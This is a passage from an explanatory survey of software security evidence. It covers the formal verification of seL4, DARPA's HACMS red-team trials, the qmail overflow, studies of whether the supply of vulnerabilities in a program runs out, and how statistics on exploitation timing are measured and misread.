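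A kernel that perfectly matches a bad specification is still unsafe, so the team also proved security properties of the specification itself. According to seL4's own account, a program running on a correctly configured kernel cannot read or change another program's data without permission, or interfere with its access to resources. For some types of processor, the proofs also cover the compiled machine code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. Not every property has been proved for every type of processor.

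The proofs depend on conditions that the project sets out in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors), written directly in the processor's own instructions, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code bring the kernel into the right initial state.
- The hardware works as documented, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly. Otherwise a faulty device or its driver could overwrite the kernel.

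The proof of confidentiality does not cover timing channels, through which one program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take. The first version (NICTA, 2013) also assumed that direct memory access by devices was switched off and that devices sent no interrupts, which are signals that prompt the processor to respond to hardware.

seL4 reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. This is the project's own count, and "defect" here means a departure from the specification, which the proof rules out in any case. The record is still useful evidence that the proof-checking software and the assumptions have held up in practice, and it shows where the remaining faults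 are.

Proving the kernel took far more work than writing it. In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) put the design and writing of the kernel at two person-years, its proof at 11 more, and improvements to the proof tools at another nine. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines and, leaving out the work on the tools, took about two hours for each line of the kernel's code. According to a 2006 estimate, fewer than 5,000 people in the world had the necessary skills. Fisher and her colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever verify all software this thoroughly, and recommended proving the parts on which the security of the rest depends.

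AI systems that write proofs could reduce the work of verifying software. A proof checker tests each step in the same way whoever wrote it, so developers would not need to trust the AI. They would still have to make sure that the specification describes the behaviour they want, because an AI can correctly prove that a program meets the wrong specification. Easier proofs would not make the hardware more reliable either. Sharing one verified kernel among many products also reduces the work needed for each. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of seL4 with its mission software for aircraft.

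### Attacks on a drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, hired professional attackers to test software of this kind in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Before the researchers changed anything, the attackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, or sent it wherever they chose.

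The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language deliberately restricted so that it cannot express every possible program. They proved that the new software would never misuse memory in the ways attackers commonly exploit, and that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. In the next phase, they used seL4 to divide the computer that handles communications and the camera into two partitions. One held the code for talking to the ground station, and the other ran camera software on ordinary Linux. The researchers expected the Linux partition to have vulnerabilities, so they gave the red team full control of it from the start.

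| Target | What the red team had | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Source code and documents | Six weeks | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | Source code and documents | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Quadcopter and helicopter with seL4 | Source code, documents and control of the Linux partition | Six weeks | No remote break-in and no escape from the partition |
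| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Control of the Linux partition, and a virus on a USB stick | One flight | Some subsystems compromised, safe flight unaffected |

In one test, the attackers destroyed the quadcopter's camera application in flight, and the flight controls kept working normally. DARPA says the helicopter's pilots noticed no loss of performance. On 6 August 2021, the agency took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hackers' convention, and invited attendees to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, reported that their attacks failed.

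The first trial makes the later ones more informative, because if the red team had failed against the original vehicles too, its failure against the new ones might only have shown that six weeks was too short. But two trials cannot show that the risk is close to zero. A team with a 10 percent chance of success in each six-week trial would fail in both 81 percent of the time. The main reason to expect the defences to hold in many more trials is the proofs, which do not cover everything. The trials excluded physical access and attacks on hardware, and jamming can still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also acknowledges that the link between the theorems about the kernel and the security analysis of the whole aircraft remained informal.

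HACMS also shows why a flaw in a system need not lead to the outcome its owner most fears. The camera partition contained exploitable software, and the attackers controlled the partition completely. That counts as a compromise of the aircraft if the security policy covers the camera, but not if it covers only the flight controls.

### Where proved code meets everything else

Other verified programs, like seL4, have had errors around the proved part and few or none inside it. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces means the same as the code it was given. In 2011 John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, reported 325 bugs that a random testing tool had found in various C compilers, including CompCert. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in its then-unverified front end and its description of the hardware. Testing that used about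 six years of processor time found no case in which the proved middle section produced wrong code.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems spread work across several computers, which have to agree on the result even when messages go missing or machines crash. By reading and testing the code, Fonseca's team found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools.

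Some of these bugs were serious enough to crash servers or give clients wrong answers, and the bugs in the tools could undermine the proof itself. In one of the systems, a crash at the wrong moment could lose stored data. The bugs show that "verified" describes only part of a product, but they don't amount to evidence of 16 possible attacks, because Fonseca's team was looking for any departure from correct behaviour, not only for ways to break in.

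The argument from attack surface and time may be weaker if people find faults mainly in a thin layer of unproved code. They then know where to test, and can hope to run out of faults if that layer stays small and rarely changes. The accumulated hazard from flaws in the code could then level off. The makers of a kernel that has to support new processors and devices every year have less reason for this hope, because each new one brings untested assumptions.

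### qmail and twenty years of careful design

Most software has not been proved correct, and its security depends on its makers' care. One example is qmail, a mail server that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote in the 1990s to replace the then dominant Sendmail, which had a long record of security holes. He divided the work among several small programs that trusted one another as little as possible, and avoided standard library routines that he thought made mistakes more likely. In March 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in the latest version.

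In 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski reported an integer overflow in qmail, which stored the lengths of some texts as 32-bit numbers. These cannot exceed about four billion. On a 64-bit computer with enough memory, a sender could supply text so long that its stored length wrapped round to a small number, and qmail would then write past the end of the memory it had set aside. Bernstein denied that this was a security hole. He replied that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each copy of the program that receives mail, so the lengths would always fit. In 2007 he wrote that nobody had found a security hole in qmail, and he doubled the prize.

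In May 2020 the security company Qualys published a remote exploit for one of the flaws Guninski had reported. Its researchers had noticed that installations usually limited memory for the program that receives mail, as Bernstein had assumed, but not for the program that delivers it to a mailbox. The exploit worked against the default configuration of the qmail package in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, on a machine with about eight gigabytes of memory. It let a stranger run commands as almost any user, but not as the administrator.

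The vulnerable code dated from the 1990s, when hardly any mail server had that much memory. Cheaper memory turned a harmless assumption into an exploitable flaw, so a program's hazard rate can rise even if nobody changes its code. A machine-checked proof that the lengths fit into 32 bits would have required somebody to state the memory limit as an assumption, and the people who packaged qmail for Debian could then have applied that limit to every component. Owners who had set such a limit were never open to this attack, although they ran the same flawed code.

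## Whether the supply of flaws in a program runs out

The qmail flaw had been in the code for more than twenty years when Qualys published an exploit for it. It may have been one of the last few flaws in the program or one of hundreds, and we can't tell which from a single case. The number matters for the argument's fourth premise because defenders can hope to find and fix every flaw if there are only a few, but not if there are a huge number.

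Bruce Schneier (2014) raised the question in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, while discussing whether the US National Security Agency should report the flaws it finds or keep them for its own attacks. If flaws are sparse, every fix removes one of the few that a rival could use. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese teams will mostly find different flaws, so fixing the ones the Americans find will hardly slow the Chinese down. Dan Geer (2015) wrote in *The Undiscovered* that removing one flaw out of six gets rid of about a sixth of the problem, but removing one out of six thousand has no detectable effect.

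Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Nobody reported it for two years, and then two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

### Four operating systems without a clear decline

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla asked whether finding and publishing flaws was making software measurably safer. He used ICAT, a US government database of publicly known vulnerabilities and the program versions they affected. He kept only the programs with at least 20 entries and known release dates, which left 1,678 vulnerabilities.

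Rescorla first followed four operating system releases: Windows NT 4.0 (111 reported flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). Each release had a fixed set of flaws when it came out, so if the supply was running out, the number of reports per quarter should have dropped as the release aged. Neither a straight-line fit nor the exponential curve that a standard reliability model predicts showed a significant decline for any of the four.

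Rescorla then grouped the flaws by the year in which the vulnerable code first appeared. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. When he combined all 1,391 flaws that he could date, the curve did fall, with a half-life of about 2.8 years by its fitted constant (his text gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another). But he thought this curve exaggerated the decline, because recently released programs could not yet have contributed any old flaws. Severe flaws seemed to run out slightly more slowly than the rest.

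Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is a weaker claim than saying the supply never shrinks. Princeton CITP's *An Inexhaustible Supply of Bugs*, a blog post about his paper, called the supply "practically inexhaustible" and described patching as a treadmill. One reader objected that a steady rate doesn't require an infinite supply and may only mean that people keep searching. Rescorla replied that in most reliability models the rate of discovery depends on how many bugs are left, so a steady rate suggests that very many remain. He compared his result to a drug trial that finds no effect, which researchers usually follow with a more sensitive study.

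### A slow decline in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), carried out such a study on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They started with version 2.3, released on 19 May 1998, and followed 15 versions over 7.5 years. They examined the source code by hand to find when each flaw had entered it, rather than relying on a database for the affected versions.

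They counted 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in the starting version. They compared the two halves of the study using 86 of these original flaws. People reported 58 in the first half and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. In the model they fitted, the expected wait for the next report of an original flaw rose from about 20 days to about 42. But the decline was slow. Half of the reported original flaws remained for at least 2.6 years after the starting version's release, and the true median lifetime is longer if some are still undiscovered.

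Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted the data acceptably. In that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, as in Anderson's K/t law, and the expected total number of flaws found has no upper limit. They used it to estimate that people had reported 67.6 percent of the original flaws. That percentage is hard to interpret without a finite total, so it is better read as a rough measure of progress than as a count of the flaws left.

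The developers also added the other 53 vulnerabilities in later versions. The number reported per million new or changed lines ranged from zero to 33 per version, with no clear improvement over time. The highest figure was for version 2.4, which introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Ozment and Schechter suspected that people had searched this security code harder than the rest.

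Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 2020. They collected 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities, 114 of which were found after the earlier study ended. The rate was roughly 20 a year up to late 2005 and 8 a year afterwards, including flaws in new code. Known flaws per line fell in almost every release. Newly written code showed no such trend, and Shi and colleagues concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. The figures for the last few releases probably understate the flaws in them, because people have had less time to find them.

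### Why the studies disagree

The two early results conflict less than they seem to. The OpenBSD data showed evidence of a decline only after four years, and the decline became statistically significant only after six. Rescorla had about three years of data on FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat 7.0, so he would probably have missed a decline as slow as OpenBSD's in either of them. One of his tests showed a significant fall for all four systems at the very end of the period, but he set this aside because the latest data were incomplete.

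Errors in dating flaws are a less convincing explanation. Ozment and Schechter criticised ICAT for often leaving out older versions that were also vulnerable, which makes flaws look younger than they are. Rescorla knew about this problem and pointed out that it would make the supply seem to run out faster, so correcting it would tend to weaken any decline in his data.

Neither study could measure how hard people searched for flaws, and the number of reports depends on that as well as on how many flaws remain. If half the flaws in a program are gone but twice as many people are searching, the reports keep arriving at the same rate. Something like this may have happened with Windows NT as more people used it. The apparent improvement in OpenBSD is uncertain for the same reason. A drop from 58 reports to 28 is almost exactly what one would expect if the supply of flaws were endless and people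 searched half as much.

Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software and the Apache Tomcat web server, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This is consistent with effort driving discovery, though a rush of reports could also bring in more people to deal with them. The OpenSSL library is a clearer case. After Heartbleed became public in 2014, its developers stepped up their work, and by the end of 2016 they were making three times as many changes a month as before and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. OpenSSL's earlier record had made it look less flawed than it was because little searching had been done. AI systems that find flaws in large numbers make old and new counts even harder to compare.

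### The quiet period and the life of a flaw

People searching for flaws also need time to learn a program. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied a decade of vulnerabilities in open and closed software and described a "honeymoon", the period between a product's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability. Its length depended mainly on how familiar people were with the code. Factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. Reusing old code in a new product can shorten the honeymoon, because attackers may already know that code well.

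The hazard rate of a new program can therefore start low, rise as attackers learn the code, and fall only later, if at all. Rescorla noticed a similar pattern in his four systems, which seemed to become somewhat less reliable at first. A maker could try to exploit the honeymoon by replacing code so often that attackers never learn it, which Geer mentions as an alternative to patching. Shi and colleagues cite later work by Clark, which found that Firefox's rapid releases did not necessarily cause more vulnerabilities.

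*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured how long flaws stayed in the code of 11 open-source projects before somebody fixed them. The average was four years, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, but it varied greatly between projects.

| Software | Time in the code | Study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, flaws in the 1998 version | median at least 2.6 years | Ozment and Schechter |
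| OpenBSD, 1998–2020 | median 1.3 years | Shi and colleagues |
| Firefox, 2011–2020 | median 10 months | Shi and colleagues |
| 11 open-source projects | mean 4 years | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
| Chromium | mean about 2 years | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
| OpenSSL | mean about 7 years | Alexopoulos and colleagues |

The two OpenBSD figures differ partly because the studies dated flaws differently. When it was unclear when a flaw arose, Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest possible date. Shi and colleagues based their main figure on the most recent change to any line the patch altered. All the figures leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, so they are probably too low.

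Flaws may last because they are hard to find or, as in OpenSSL before Heartbleed, because few people are looking, so a long lifetime does not by itself mean that a program has many flaws. But the average lifetime, together with the rate at which developers add flaws, gives an estimate of how many the program will have. If developers add ten a year and each stays in the code for four years on average, the program will settle at about 40 flaws. Fixing flaws twice as fast can bring this down to 20, but to get close to zero, the developers also have to stop adding them.

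### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many frogs live in a pond. They catch some, mark them, let them go, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. Geer proposed doing the same with software flaws. If one team finds n₁ flaws, a second team working independently finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

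The first team should have found the same share of all the flaws as it found of the second team's. Suppose the teams find 30 and 20 flaws, with 6 in common. The first team found 6 of the second team's 20, or 30 percent, so its 30 flaws should be about 30 percent of the total, which is then about 100. With only one flaw in common, the estimate rises to 600.

One shared flaw more or less changes the estimate a lot when the overlap is this small. Geer recommends a corrected formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 92 in the first case and about 325 in the second. The first estimate barely changes, but the second falls by almost half, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on an estimate based on one shared flaw.

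Both formulas assume that every flaw is equally easy to find, and Schneier's point about Heartbleed suggests that this is wrong. A program might have 20 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 50 percent chance of finding, and 1,000 hard ones, each with a 1 percent chance. Two teams would each find about ten easy flaws and ten hard ones. They would have about five flaws in common, nearly all of them easy, so the simple formula would give a total of about 80 when the program has 1,020. The estimate can also be too high if the teams search separate parts of the program, because they will then find no flaws in common even if it has few.

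Geer reports a partial remedy from software engineering, which is to group flaws by how hard they are to find and make a separate estimate for each group. This works only if the teams find some of the same flaws in every group. It is least likely to work for the flaws that are hardest to find, which matter most when the attackers are skilled.

A second method needs only one series of searches. If people remove a constant share of the remaining flaws in each period, and find n₁ in the first and n₂ in the second, the original total is n₁²/(n₁ − n₂). Geer suggested applying this method to the OpenBSD study. Its figures of 58 and 28 give a total of about 112 original flaws, with 26 left at the end of the study. The estimate again assumes that people searched equally hard in both halves.

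### Whether anyone else would have found the flaw

Fixing a flaw protects a system only if an attacker would otherwise have used it, so the benefit depends on the rate of rediscovery, the chance that somebody else will find the same flaw independently. Suppose the first team above are defenders and the second are attackers. If the teams have six flaws in common, the defenders' 30 fixes remove 6 of the attackers' 20 flaws, but if they have only one in common, the fixes remove just that one. Even in the better case the attackers have 14 flaws left to use, so a program with only about 100 flaws is far from safe.

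Rescorla worked out when it makes sense to publish a flaw along with its fix. Publication tells attackers about the flaw while many owners have yet to install the patch. Call the cost of the resulting break-ins C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there is a chance p that an attacker will discover the flaw anyway. In that case there will be secret attacks, at a cost of C_priv, before the flaw becomes public and causes the same C_pub. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

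p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks would do half as much damage as the public ones, p has to be more than 67 percent for publication to be worthwhile. Rescorla thought p was usually far lower, and doubted that routine publication was worthwhile. But he acknowledged that faster patching changes the result. If owners install updates so quickly that C_pub is only a tenth of C_priv, p needs to be a little over 9 percent. He also agreed that the calculation is different when attackers are already using the flaw, since publication then has an immediate benefit.

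Two well-known estimates of rediscovery date from 2017. The RAND Corporation studied a private stock of more than 200 zero-day flaws and put the rate at 5.7 percent a year. RAND could count a rediscovery only when somebody made the flaw public, although The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* describes these as discoveries by foreign governments and other intruders. At a steady 5.7 percent a year, about 44 percent of such a stock would become known within ten years. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent of them were found independently by at least two people within a year.

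The two estimates cover different kinds of flaws. The people who built RAND's stock wanted exploits that would keep working, so they had good reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find. Herr and his colleagues relied largely on flaws reported to the software's makers, including easier ones in programs that many people search with similar tools, often for a reward. Their method also counted second finders who reported a flaw before the fix came out, while RAND's missed anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret. Defenders most need to know the chance that attackers already have, or will soon find, a flaw that is about to be fixed, and neither figure measures that.

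### Few flaws in one program, many in the world

Robert Graham, writing for Errata Security, argued that both answers to Schneier's question can be right. Years of intensive searching have made flaws sparse in programs such as Chrome. But so much code exists, and programmers add to it so quickly, that fixing flaws has hardly reduced the total number. Graham wrote that flaws in Windows "fell out of trees" fifteen years earlier, and he took the price of a good attack on an iPhone, up to a million dollars, as evidence of how hard flaws in well-searched software had become to find.

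OpenBSD's record fits this position well. Graham also names OpenSSL as a success, but it fits less well because, before Heartbleed, it was important software that had not been heavily searched for flaws. An owner usually depends on many programs, and some of them have probably had little attention from anyone but attackers.

Android, Google's operating system for phones, is a test of whether the supply of flaws in a large, changing program can shrink. Most of its serious flaws used to be memory-safety errors, which memory-safe languages are designed to prevent. From about 2019, Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in such languages, including Rust, and left most of the old code in place. Google reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and from 76 to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share dropped below 20 percent.

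The sharp drop suggests that flaws in old code do run out, and that most of the flaws people used to find each year were in recently written code. If old code had an endless supply, changing how new code was written would not have reduced the number so much. The lifetimes of flaws support this explanation. If flaws disappear at a constant rate and last four years on average, as in the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, only about 29 percent remain after five years. A loss of interest among searchers is unlikely to explain the decline, since Google kept paying outsiders to report flaws in Android throughout this period. However, Google also strengthened its testing and other defences in those years, so the new languages may not account for the whole decline. The decline also covers only one class of flaw, since Rust does not prevent mistakes in a program's design.

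## Records of which vulnerabilities are exploited, and how soon

A software flaw harms nobody until an attacker uses it, and most known flaws have never appeared in a recorded attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected the public evidence of exploitation for the Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL). On 3 November 2026 their database held 418,263 CVE records, with evidence that attackers had exploited 3,690 of them, or about 0.9 percent. The share would be 1.1 percent of the 327,000 entries counted in April.

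### How many known flaws attackers use

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and EPSS, a project that predicts which flaws attackers will use, have estimated a much higher share, near 6 percent. In a collection as large as CIRCL's, that would be about 25,000 flaws.

The two estimates rest on different kinds of evidence. A flaw usually enters a catalogue after somebody has noticed an attack, identified the flaw behind it, and published the finding. The higher estimate draws on attack telemetry, the automatic reports that security products send from many networks. A sensor can register an attempt whenever traffic matches a known pattern of attack, even if nobody ever writes about it. It can also register an old exploit sent to thousands of addresses, none of which belongs to a vulnerable machine. Some catalogues share this weakness because they accept evidence from honeypots, decoy computers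 that record attempts against themselves. Both percentages can therefore include attacks that failed, and both leave out attacks that nobody recognised.

The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader catalogue than CISA's. In 2025 VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its catalogue, while CISA added 245 to its own (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026*). VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited about 1 percent of that year's CVEs by the end of December. The share will rise, since attackers sometimes start exploiting a flaw years after its publication.

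Many flaws have no known exploitation even when they have been publicized or exploit code is available. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports an analysis by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, of flaws disclosed in 2023. Of the flaws with at least one public exploit or demonstration, 72 percent had no known exploitation. Of the flaws that the media covered, 58 percent had none.

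The difficulty of exploiting a flaw seems to matter more. Attackers quickly exploited a login flaw in a WordPress payments plugin once an exploit was available, because it was simple enough to use automatically against many sites. They took much longer to exploit a memory flaw in Fortinet's VPN software, although it had immediate publicity and public exploits. They had to get past several of the device's protections to use it.

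A low share of exploited flaws is less reassuring for someone who runs a lot of software. Suppose an owner's programs acquire 100 known flaws over the years, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being exploited somewhere. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is then 63 percent. With a 6 percent chance per flaw, it rises to 99.8 percent. These are the chances of exploitation anywhere in the world, not specifically on this owner's machines.

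### A misread 28 percent

Foxxe Labs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* (2026) gives a much higher figure, "28% of CVEs exploited within 24 hours". If that were true of CIRCL's collection, attackers would have exploited about 118,000 flaws within a day of publication, which is 32 times the number for which the collection has evidence of exploitation at any time.

The number comes from Garrity's *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (2025). VulnCheck identified 159 flaws with first public evidence of exploitation in the first quarter of 2025. For 28.3 percent of these, the evidence appeared within a day of the CVE's publication. *159 CVEs Exploited in Q1 2025* (The Hacker News, 2025) gives the count as 45. Garrity's opening paragraph describes them as 28.3 percent "of vulnerabilities", which probably led to the misreading, but his list of findings makes clear that he means exploited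 ones.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown of how long after publication the first evidence of exploitation appeared:

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence | Exploited flaws added in 2025 (884) | Added in first half of 2026 (495) |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 26% | 32% |
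| 1–2 years | 10% | 11% |
| 2–4 years | 13% | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 13% | 11% |

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the share people thought they were quoting, that of all new CVEs exploited on or before the day of publication. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its catalogue, or 1.4 for every 100 new CVEs, which implies about 35,000 new CVEs. Attackers had exploited 116 of the 495 on or before the day of publication, or about one in 300 of all new CVEs.

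Attacks often come before the CVE entry, so those 116 entries are not all cases of attackers reading an entry and striking within hours. The maker learns of the attack, prepares a fix, and publishes the fix, the CVE entry and the news of exploitation together. Garrity thinks this is why operating systems have the highest share of same-day exploitation, since companies such as Microsoft and Apple frequently announce attacks in their security advisories. He adds that same-day cases are not all zero-days.

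The table gives mixed evidence on whether attackers are speeding up. The share exploited by publication day fell between 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80, according to Garrity's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). About 200 of the CVEs published in that half-year had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, much as in 2024 and 2025. The number of new CVEs rose by 45 percent from the previous six months, while the number of new exploited flaws rose by only 10 percent. Some of the new CVEs will probably be added to the catalogue of exploited flaws later.

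### Why Mandiant's average turned negative

The best-known measure of speed is Mandiant's mean time to exploit. It is the average number of days, across exploited flaws, from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation, with a negative number if exploitation came first. Mandiant put the mean at 63 days for flaws from 2018–19, 44 for 2020 and early 2021, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. It fell to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

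The samples contain only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, 246 in the 2021–22 sample and 138 in the 2023 sample, out of tens of thousands disclosed in those years. The average of −7 days therefore doesn't apply to newly disclosed flaws in general, most of which have no recorded attacks.

The average also combines zero-days, which lower it, with flaws that attackers first used after a patch, which raise it. A change in the proportions can therefore change the average even if attackers work at the same pace. Suppose attackers start using zero-days 30 days before the patch on average, and the other flaws 60 days after it. The mean is about 4 days if zero-days make up 62 percent of the sample, as they did in 2021–22, and −3 days if they make up 70 percent, as they did in 2023. Mandiant's actual average fell by 27 days between those samples, so the change in proportions was probably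 not the only cause, and Mandiant also found that attackers were exploiting patched flaws sooner.

A few unusual cases can matter as much. In *Think Fast* (2020), Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan mention a flaw with a 2010 CVE number that attackers were first seen using in 2019. If 123 flaws have a mean of 5 days, adding one that attackers first used two years after its patch raises the mean to about 11 days. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, Mandiant left 15 outliers out of its 2023 figure. The 2021–22 sample included seven flaws that had no patch, for which Mandiant counted the days up to the end of the year. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* reports that without this rule the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32.

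Software makers also affect the average. In 2021 and 2022, they patched 101 of 153 zero-days within a week of the first known exploitation. If they had taken a month longer to patch each one, the average would have dropped without any change in what attackers did. Better investigation can also lower the average, because finding an earlier attack makes the date of first known exploitation earlier.

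A more negative average does not necessarily mean more zero-days either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report that Google tracked 100 zero-days exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. They see signs that the annual number is levelling off, though they can count only detected zero-days.

Even for a zero-day, a prompt patch can prevent most of the harm. In 2025 at least two groups of attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before it was patched. Mandiant found that three more groups used the flaw after the patches came out in late July. An owner who installed the patches at once was protected from new attacks by those three groups through that flaw, though the earlier groups could already have broken in.

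### Severe flaws and the date of listing

Another security company, Rapid7 (2026), counted 71 newly disclosed flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2024 and 146 in 2025. It included only flaws that scored 7 or more out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. The company concluded that the time defenders once had to prepare had largely disappeared.

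The doubling deserves attention, but the interval would shrink even without faster attacks if CISA received or processed evidence of exploitation sooner. In the first quarter of 2025, for instance, CISA added 73 flaws, and VulnCheck found earlier public evidence of exploitation for all but 12 of them. In its own data, VulnCheck found little change between 2024 and 2025 in how soon exploitation followed publication. But VulnCheck's catalogue covers many more products, including small WordPress plugins, so Rapid7 may have detected a real change in attacks on severe flaws that the broader data obscures.

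### Dates that belong to the catalogue

The difference between when a flaw is listed and when it is attacked affects nearly all the public evidence. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 identifiers with evidence of exploitation, including 68 flaws without CVE numbers. For each flaw, they took the earliest dated evidence available and recorded the source of the date.

In 2,401 cases, the exploitation date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 dates came from first-hand observation, almost always by honeypots run by Shadowserver, an organisation that monitors attacks across the internet. Another 343 came from Telegram posts that a language model classified as reports of exploitation.

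Many listing dates came from bulk additions. CISA listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue opened. In all, 1,041 of the exploitation dates fell on days when a large batch was listed or imported. In those cases exploitation had begun earlier, often by years.

Dates for patches were scarcer still. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found dated evidence of a patch for only 590 flaws, or 15.7 percent. Many of the others certainly had patches, but their records did not say when the patch came out. The researchers set aside 135 of the 590 because the exploitation date fell on a batch day, and another 89 because both events had the same date and they could not tell which came first. That left 366:

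- For 307 flaws, the patch came before the evidence of exploitation, by a median of 188 days.
- For 59, it came afterwards, by a median of 7.6 days.

The 16 percent share of zero-days among exploited flaws may be too low, because a late listing can make a zero-day look like an attack on a patched flaw. Mandiant's 2023 sample put the share at 70 percent. If attackers begin in January, the maker publishes a fix in February and a catalogue lists the flaw in March, the recorded dates put the fix before the attack. The 7.6-day wait for a patch is also uncertain. For 50 of the 59 flaws, the exploitation date was a catalogue listing, and 42 of the patch dates were for fixes from Red Hat, which distributes other people's software and may publish a fix well after its original author does. Late listings make the wait look shorter and late fixes make it look longer, so the true figure could be higher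 or lower.

The researchers also caught errors in their data. In an early version of the study, 40 percent of the exploitation dates were the dates on which someone published exploit code. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Later they found that one catalogue had filled in missing listing dates with the time of the CVE's publication. Keeping those dates would have raised the number exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157, with most of the extra cases early by a fraction of a second.

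These differences help explain how companies and researchers can arrive at such different times for what sounds like the same event:

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Patch released | First known exploitation | Mean of −7 days (estimate) |
| Rapid7, 2025, severe flaws | CVE published | CISA lists the flaw | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | CVE published | First evidence of exploitation | Median 80 days |
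| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, flaws with evidence after disclosure | Flaw disclosed | Earliest dated evidence, often a listing | Median 298 days |

The longest of these times is the least safe guide for an owner deciding how quickly to patch. The data behind it include many old flaws that were added to the catalogues late, and a flaw can be listed long after it is first attacked.

### Attacks that went unnoticed for months

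In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş studied how long attackers had been using zero-days before anyone else knew. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The hidden attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, and averaged 312 days.
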